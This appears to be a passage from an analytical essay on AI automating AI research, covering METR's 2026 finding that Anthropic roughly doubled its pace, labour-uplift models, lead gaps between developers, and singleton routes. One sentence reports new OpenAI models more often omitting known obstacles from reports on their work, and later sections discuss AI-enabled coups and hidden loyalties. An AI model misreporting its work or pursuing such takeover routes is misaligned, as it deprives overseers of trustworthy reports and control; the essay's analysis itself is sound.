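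Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that the most important part cannot be done in parallel. His model follows Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a fraction *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If 90 per cent of research is routine and can be divided among agents, a hundred agents make research as a whole about nine times as fast, and a million make it only about ten times as fast. Liang thinks the remaining tenth consists of new ideas, each of which depends on understanding the results of the previous one.

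Liang also models a project in which several people each direct their own agents. When each person produces more, everyone else has more to check and combine. With the values he chose, agents that make each person ten times as productive reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the project still takes 55 per cent as long as before, rather than a tenth as long. He did not measure these values, so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect.

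Even if the bottleneck is real, it does not rule out a fast takeoff. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could work through a year's worth of successive insights in less than four days if it did not have to wait for experiments. Liang accepts this and says such a takeoff would be fast for people but slow from the AI's point of view. He also expects his model to fail if AI systems become able to learn during a task, because work that was new at the start would become routine by the end.

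The model understates the benefit of parallel work in one respect. Ideas may have to come in sequence, but many agents can look for the next one at the same time. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding it on any given day, a single agent would need a thousand days on average, while a thousand agents with independent chances would need less than two. But copies of the same language model are not independent. If they all try the same few approaches, most of this gain disappears, so a swarm with varied ideas could be far more useful than a larger swarm without them.

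Researchers who model automated AI research make very different assumptions about how much adding researchers or agents speeds up progress. Naam notes that Alan Chan and colleagues assume a doubling of research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so two researchers achieve more together than they would separately. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams fits logarithmic returns or worse. With logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 brings the same gain as going from 100 to 1,000. He accepts that more agents can often solve a problem sooner, but he has doubts about harder problems and would like more experimental evidence.

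The same assumptions affect how far ahead a leading company could get. Suppose it can run ten times as many agents as its nearest rival. If research speed rises with the number of agents to the power of 0.1, one of the weaker relationships Naam uses as an illustration, the leader's research is only 26 per cent faster than the rival's. Under Chan and colleagues' assumption, it is about 24 times as fast.

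## Measured acceleration inside AI companies, 2026

Most of the agents that do AI research work inside a few companies, so outsiders have trouble judging how much extra agents add to that research. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI was doing. Anthropic also let METR study its internal data, and METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

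### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude language models wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company also tests how much Claude can speed up the code that trains a small AI model. An earlier Claude model made the code run at about 3 times its original speed, and a later one reached about 52 times. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

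None of these figures measures the rate of progress, which is how much the company's models improve in a given time. Claude could write all of Anthropic's code without speeding anything up, if it only wrote what the staff would have written in the same time. Agents do best with a fixed goal and an automatic score, and the training-code test has both. Its gains are also weak evidence about large training runs, because engineers have already worked hard to optimise the code for those. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, barely shortened Gemini's training.

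The share of research that Claude leads is a more relevant measure, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share also doesn't determine how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest went at the old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because Claude needs time and supervision.

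Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate from the growth in Anthropic's code how much AI had increased research output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this does not mean eight times as much research. But under all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output if each line of code is as valuable as before. That is a large assumption, because AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that previously wouldn't have seemed worth writing. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him and that, apart from him, only Claude checked his mathematics.

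AI companies can survey staff about uplift directly, but people find it hard to estimate. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the size of the company's staff survey and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall risk. By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

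### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's own study ran for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR set out to measure whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether bottlenecks would prevent further acceleration. It saw far more than any outsider had before. METR's list of the data, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, staff numbers, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI did autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members.

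The main public result comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capabilities index. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

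METR combined this with evidence it could not publish and judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The acceleration surprised METR's staff. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, they had doubted that progress would speed up much because research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

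METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative estimate of AI's share as about 80 per cent. If a company's pace of progress has doubled, this would mean that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The estimate applies to October 2026, not to the whole year. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

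AI mostly contributed by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that autonomous work by AI was not the main source of the speed-up, although METR saw some signs that it would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The speed-up is evidence for recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but not for the first step of the singleton argument, because people still directed the work.

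METR also looked for bottlenecks that might block further progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It found no significant ones, but it had little confidence in this finding because its view of them changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, having read both the public and private versions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

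### How firm the estimate is

The estimate depends on which models and benchmarks the analysis includes:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's index and its newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
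| METR, using other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from other companies | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

All of these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but a doubling is much less certain. The figure of 1.1 would mean hardly anything had changed, and the confidence interval around 1.9 covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method.

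METR lists reasons why its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, where language models have improved fastest. Causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thought. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling is a return to normal. The estimate could instead be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated increases in models' real-world impact. It would also become too low if AI took over more research tasks.

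Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. METR could still publish its conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should on a question this important.

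METR's researchers disagreed even after seeing the unpublished evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Most, but not all, of the project's staff accepted the doubling. The researchers depended on what Anthropic chose to provide. The company refused a small number of requests, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

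The hidden evidence may well support the conclusion more strongly than the public evidence, since METR's staff saw it and most of them changed their minds. But readers outside the company have one index, a range of possible analyses and the word of a well-informed evaluator. These are good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but weaker evidence for any particular estimate of how much.

### Why earlier evidence pointed the other way

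Until November, one could reasonably conclude from the public data that AI had not sped up its own development much, as Naam did in September. He saw no clear progress by models on OpenAI's real research tasks, for example, and he estimated that the self-improvement loop was far too weak to sustain itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

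Public indexes of AI capability had accelerated earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four capability measures and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models rather than to AI doing the research. A new method like this can speed up progress for a while without any feedback loop.

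Anthropic had made a similar claim about its own index, whose scores began rising faster with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that model's system card, records that Anthropic attributed the faster rise to advances by human researchers. It also notes that a model's score reflects the work that went into building the model, not what the model will contribute to its successors. If AI started to help much more in the summer, the index would not show it until models trained after that point had been scored.

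Those newer models existed but had not been released. The Indian Express lists three that Anthropic had finished training by the time of METR's assessment, code-named Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could still claim a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue the steeper climb.

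The new models explain only part of the difference, since the Haiku 5.5 system card had already given 1.7 times and they raised the estimate by just 0.2. They mainly make a one-off jump less likely. The rest of the gap between Naam and METR comes largely from what they measured. Naam was looking for an explosion across the industry, while METR compared one company with its own past. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, which suggests that some of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic, either because it uses AI better or because it started from a slower rate.

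### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that increase by working back from overall progress to labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

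The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, all the additional growth has to come from efficiency. If each used to contribute one unit of growth, doubling the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one requires efficiency to contribute three, which is three times its earlier rate. If efficiency had contributed two-thirds of the original growth, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

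This step assumes that each index point represents about the same proportional gain in effective compute. It also assumes that compute did not grow faster, which is the finding METR was most confident about.

Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas model to get from efficiency to labour, giving labour and experiments equal weight. If compute for experiments stays fixed, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much.

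These figures depend heavily on the equal weights. If labour had a third of the weight, the same gains would need 8 and 27 times as much labour. With the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier laboratory example, no amount of labour could more than double the rate. An acceleration as large as Cotra infers would then need some other explanation, such as AI making each experiment cheaper or more informative.

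Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset the rising difficulty. A faster pace requires total labour to grow faster too, but hiring continues at roughly the old rate, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to maintain that pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the uplift today, after several months of faster progress, may be about 10, although she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

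The size of this last adjustment depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency normally triples each year and that the return to research is 1. If there is also no duplicated effort, research effort must double whenever efficiency doubles, just to keep the pace constant. Cotra's square-root rule then gives the following uplifts:

| Growth of efficiency compared with before | Labour uplift at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
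|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 14 | 32 |
| 3 times | 9 | 27 | 81 |

An uplift of 10 fits the top row, but the bottom row soon gives numbers that nobody at Anthropic has reported. If efficiency really is growing three times as fast, then either the acceleration is very recent or ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than the rate used to calculate these figures.

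Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean the speedup research would get if each researcher did everything ten times faster. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved a tenfold uplift by hiring any number of people.

Cotra points out that 10 is close to the 12 that staff reported. The agreement is weak evidence, because METR gave those reports very little weight and her range is wide. Her calculation is most useful as a consistency check. Anyone who accepts the doubling and a model of research roughly like hers must also accept that AI is multiplying researchers' output several times over.

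### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation, in which better models keep raising the uplift and the uplift keeps producing better models, leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her third step, much of each increase in uplift only offsets harder problems, which is a reason to be cautious about the extrapolation.

Her numbers also do not show that the loop can sustain itself. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times the labour raises total research effort only about 3.2 times. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, a self-sustaining loop would have required effort to rise more than ninefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 alone. So even a tenfold uplift would leave the loop, on average since early 2025, at less than half the strength it needs. That average is a poor guide to the past few months, when the uplift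 seems to have risen fastest. The best test will be whether the rate keeps rising during 2027 or stays near double.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company promises to take as its models improve, includes a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

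Cotra thinks it already has. METR's central estimate supports her, but it uses a different baseline from the policy. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025 and suspected that Anthropic's early growth had been unusually slow. A faster earlier period would raise the threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

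### OpenAI's figures and its self-improvement rating

OpenAI's data show a similar trend, but the results are more uneven. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's coding agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that people remained central to its research.

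OpenAI's researchers still used the agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, 62 per cent more than in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use was worth $23,000, more than double the September figure.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. These answers imply a much smaller uplift than Anthropic's polls. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The compute answer implies a figure of about 1.4 if labour and experiments matter equally. The questions were hypothetical, and a manager may be reluctant to give up colleagues however capable the agents are. But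 the contrast with a reported uplift of 12 times shows how strongly such figures depend on the wording of the question. Real differences between the companies may also explain some of the gap.

On 17 November, OpenAI published the system card for two new models. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and that this was the first model with that rating it had released to the public. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "High" meant that a model helped every researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", included producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

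The rating therefore describes how useful the model could be as an assistant. It is compatible with a doubling of progress but does not confirm one. According to the system card, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, which would make automated research harder to check.

### The pace compared with AI 2027 and Bostrom's classes

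The best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which a leading American company automates its research and reaches superintelligence by December 2027. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* explains the reasoning behind this speed. It defines a series of milestones and estimates how long people alone would take to get from each one to the next by improving software. It then estimates a progress multiplier for each milestone, which is how many times faster research would go with the AI available at that point. For example, a step that would take people ten years would take under five months with a multiplier of 25. For the last milestone, superintelligence, the multiplier reaches 2,000.

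The authors acknowledged that they based these numbers largely on intuition. Their central date for the final milestone was April 2028, a few months later than in the scenario, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The scenario's multiplier applies to algorithmic progress, so it should be compared with Cotra's 2 to 3, not with METR's doubling of overall progress. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. If the true figure for Anthropic in October 2026 is 2 to 3, the company is roughly on that path or slightly ahead of it. Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead.

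Other measures had given a different impression. In an earlier self-assessment, AI 2027 judged that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the speed it had predicted. Second Thoughts, which mentions that result, argues that the uplift to AI research is the most important part of the forecast. If so, progress can be behind schedule on most measures and still on course for the scenario's later stages. It is also possible that the uplift is on schedule now but the later stages will not follow. The scenario requires the multiplier to rise from about 3 to 2,000 within a year, and being on schedule at the low end is weak evidence that it will.

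Other 2026 forecasts give similar dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, placed a superhuman AI researcher around 2027 in its November update. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's own data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than those Claude already leads. The OpenAI figures give some reason to doubt this, since agents there did well at monitoring training runs but much worse at launching them.

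On Bostrom's scale, none of this is a fast takeoff, which would last days at most. A constant doubling of the pace would turn ten years of ordinary progress into five. Even AI 2027 describes a moderate takeoff, with nine months between a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. Cotra's extrapolation of less than a year is also moderate. To make ten years of progress in a day, a company would need a multiplier of about 3,650. It would also have to train each new generation of models within hours, whereas Anthropic's latest models finished training a month or more apart.

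## How large the leader's advantage is and what it could become

An acceleration at one company brings a singleton closer only if its rivals fail to keep up. On public benchmarks, the leader's closest rivals have kept up. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even 100 days. Epoch counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

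This count makes the lead look more contested than it was, because it tracks models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so one company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

The scores from June 2026 give a better idea of the distance between companies. The last column of the table converts points into time at 14 points a year, which is how fast the top score has risen since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

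| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate time behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months |

OpenAI and Anthropic were level, and the others were roughly half a year behind. Even the six-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain, because their confidence intervals overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since June.

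Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long capabilities take to become widely available. According to Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month lag is measured to the point where an open model is no longer significantly worse than an earlier leader. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, or about seven months at the recent rate of progress. If doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, eight points correspond to about 3.4 times as much effective compute.

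The gap between countries is similar. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

### Why gaps stay small and what the index leaves out

Rivals catch up partly because knowledge spreads through published methods, staff who change employers, and distillation, in which rivals train their own models on a released model's outputs. Many developers also buy similar chips from the same few suppliers.

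Companies can reverse much of this by no longer publishing, restricting what customers may do with a model's outputs, or keeping the best model for internal use. Money and chips are also harder for a follower to get than methods are to copy. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that the two or three companies with the best models also have the resources to build the next ones.

The index does not measure a lead that comes from unreleased models. Suppose one company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while its rival releases models immediately. If their public scores are equal, the first company is three months ahead. Such delays do occur. Anthropic had several finished but unreleased models when METR assessed it. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate for open-weight models may be too low, both for this reason and because those models tend to do worse on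 private benchmarks than on public ones.

The index also scores individual models without counting how many copies a company can run, so two companies with equal scores could have very different amounts of AI labour for their next round of research.

METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, so the gaps may be about to grow. If one company progressed twice as fast as its rivals, its lead would grow each year by a year of their progress. But Anthropic's rivals may have sped up too.

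### What a four-month lead could become

A small gap today could become a large one even if the follower doesn't slow down. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, exactly four months later. If capability grows exponentially, the ratio between them stays constant. If it doubles every four months, for example, the leader is always twice as capable.

Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, so that the leader's capability is *A* = 1/(*t*\* − *t*), where *t*\* is the date of the asymptote and time is in months. The follower's capability is 1/(*t*\* − *t* + 4). Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 1 + 4/(*t*\* − *t*), which rises as the asymptote approaches:

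| Time before the leader's asymptote | Ratio under exponential growth | Ratio under hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.67 |
| 2 months | 2 | 3 |
| 1 week | 2 | 18 |
| 1 day | 2 | 123 |

A year before the asymptote, the leader in the hyperbolic case is only a third more capable than the follower, a smaller lead than in the exponential case. Judged by that gap alone, the hyperbolic race would look safer. Small gaps in 2026 are good evidence that nobody has a decisive advantage now, but weak evidence about whether someone could gain one in a later, faster phase.

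Forethought's essay on intelligence explosions predicts a minimum time for each turn of the loop, so the last rows of the table are unlikely to describe anything real. If each turn takes at least a month, a four-month lead is worth at most four turns. The leader would then be at most 16 times as capable as the follower if each turn doubles capability, but up to 10,000 times as capable if each turn multiplies it by ten, so a minimum time doesn't guarantee that the gap stays manageable.

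The leader will also reach a limit set by hardware, algorithms or data. If the follower faces the same limit, it gets there four months later and the ratio returns to 1. The leader would then have had only a few months to use its advantage. It would have longer if it could obstruct the follower, or if the follower's limit were lower because it had fewer chips.

### Whether the lead would last

All this assumes that the follower stays exactly four months behind. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could produce a dominant power because a company could plausibly keep its lead for long enough. He assumed a takeoff like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a country with a 30-year technological lead could have conquered the world during or after the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in the faster takeoff.

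The shorter figure is about four months, close to the gaps Epoch measures. Kokotajlo thought leads of this size were fairly common in technology. He argued that nobody kept a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution because spies had decades to steal from a whole economy. An AI company would only have to keep its ideas secret for a few months or years.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has secret ideas that its rival would need three years to discover. If everyone starts to discover things ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months, even though the leader has kept all its secrets. By his own reasoning, the leader would still need a three-year lead to dominate a takeoff of that speed.

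He compares the race to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. This corresponds to the four-month calculation, in which each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much smaller. The wind stands for public discoveries that both projects can use.

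Commenters on the review asked whether power depends more on the lead in ideas than on the lead in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. If so, some of his original argument would still hold, but not for a leader that gets most of its progress from public discoveries, since its lead in ideas would hardly grow. Another commenter suggested that research might speed up far more than leaks and spying do, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough.

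He still thought one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. According to his review, Paul Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought this implausible for a company.

The argument therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress is private. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that rivals have so far learned or rediscovered most of what the leaders know within months. This could change if AI does more of the research and its discoveries stay on the company's computers.

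### When secrecy pays

Keeping discoveries private can also slow a project down, because a project that sells nothing has less money for chips. In a simple model, a project's capability is *H*^*a* × *S*^*b*, where *H* is the hardware it buys with its earnings, *S* is the software it writes for itself, and the exponents *a* and *b* measure how much each input matters. The project divides its effort between earning money and improving its software, and it grows fastest when it spends a share *b*/(*a* + *b*) of that effort on software. If both inputs matter equally, it should spend half its effort on earning money, however cheap chips become. Under these assumptions, a project that stopped earning money to work only on its software would grow more slowly.

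If *a* + *b* is greater than 1, growth accelerates, and a leader with secret software widens its lead. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the leader keeps the same proportional advantage. Acceleration favours a single winner only if the important improvements stay private, because if developers publish or license their software, a rival with enough money can run the best version on its own chips and eliminate the head start.

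AI companies sell access to their models while keeping the weights and many of the methods secret, so they can earn money for chips without handing over their software. This weakens the objection that a secretive project would soon run out of funds. But competitors can still train their own models on the answers these companies sell, a technique called distillation.

### From a lead to control

A project that got far ahead would have a great deal of skilled AI labour, but no more factories, power stations or soldiers than before. It could design better weapons or robots in days and still need years to build the factories to make them. Until then, it would depend on people who could withhold electricity, chips and legal permission. If its lead lasted only a few months, it would not have time to build its own industrial base, so it would have to take over existing institutions or find a way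 to make the lead last.

Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the United States government with the help of advanced AI, through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks rather than by fighting it. He usually assumes that AI systems have already taken over the company. Small groups have often gained control of much larger organisations, so the company would not need more resources than the government.

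*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a more direct version. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part, but AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if somebody has hidden such a loyalty in them, or if a small group has exclusive access to the best models for planning, hacking and weapons design. Even a short lead could provide that access. However, a coup captures only one state. A group that took over the United States would still face China, so it would need a second advantage, over the rest of the world, to create a singleton.

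A country could also come to dominate by growing, without attacking anyone, a possibility Davidson explored in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and its economy doubles every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. Its share passes 90 per cent after about five years. But if an equally large rival copied the leader and began doubling every year just one year later, the leader would never have more than twice the rival's output. The ratio would keep rising only if growth accelerated, as in the hyperbolic example.

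Growth on this scale would also be easy to see. Other countries could refuse to sell the leader minerals and machinery, or threaten it while they were still strong enough. Five years would give them much more time to respond than they would have in a coup.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might act before a lead became decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country control. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical strikes on data centres. The threat of it should discourage each state from bidding for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

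Data centres are attractive targets because they are large, fixed and dependent on outside power. If the threat of attack works, it prevents a singleton even if rivals can't match the leader's models, since a state a year behind in AI could still damage a data centre's power supply.

But deterrence requires rivals to notice the bid in time. They can use satellites to watch a data centre being built, but not to detect a better training method. In the hyperbolic example, the leader goes from three times the follower's capability to 18 times in less than two months. In that time, a government would have to detect the change, judge how serious it was and decide to attack. Outside evaluators have found it difficult to detect such changes even with a company's cooperation.

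Unlike a nuclear attack, which is usually obvious, "too much AI progress" has no agreed threshold. A state might attack a project that posed no threat, or hold back because it feared escalation. The leader could also spread its work over many sites or use the same AI to improve its defences. Sabotage is therefore more credible against a bid that takes years and needs huge new facilities than against a sudden software improvement on existing chips.

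### Agreement as a route to a singleton

Rivals could instead agree to limit the race. An agreement strong enough to bind everyone could create a singleton by consent, without a winner.

A company with a four-month lead would lose it by pausing alone for four months, so it has a reason to want others to pause too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. The evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide a lead. A singleton would also need the authority to order companies to stop, including those that had never made the pledge.

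Later that month, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue and the channel may help each government avoid misreading what the other is doing. But talks alone do not limit what either country builds, and each government keeps final authority over its own companies.

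Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, helped write a more ambitious plan called "AI 2040". According to Lawfare, the plan aims to delay superintelligence by having the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to each other, so that neither feels compelled to race. Transparency would address the main weakness of deterrence, because each side could tell in advance if the other was about to break away. With transparency alone, however, the two governments would still decide separately how to respond.

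Toby Ord lists stronger measures in Forethought's essay, including a monthly limit on capability gains, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some forms of recursive self-improvement. One country could impose these on its own companies. Enforcing them everywhere would require inspectors with access to every large data centre and an institution with the power to overrule any government that refused to comply. That institution would still not be a singleton if its power covered only AI.
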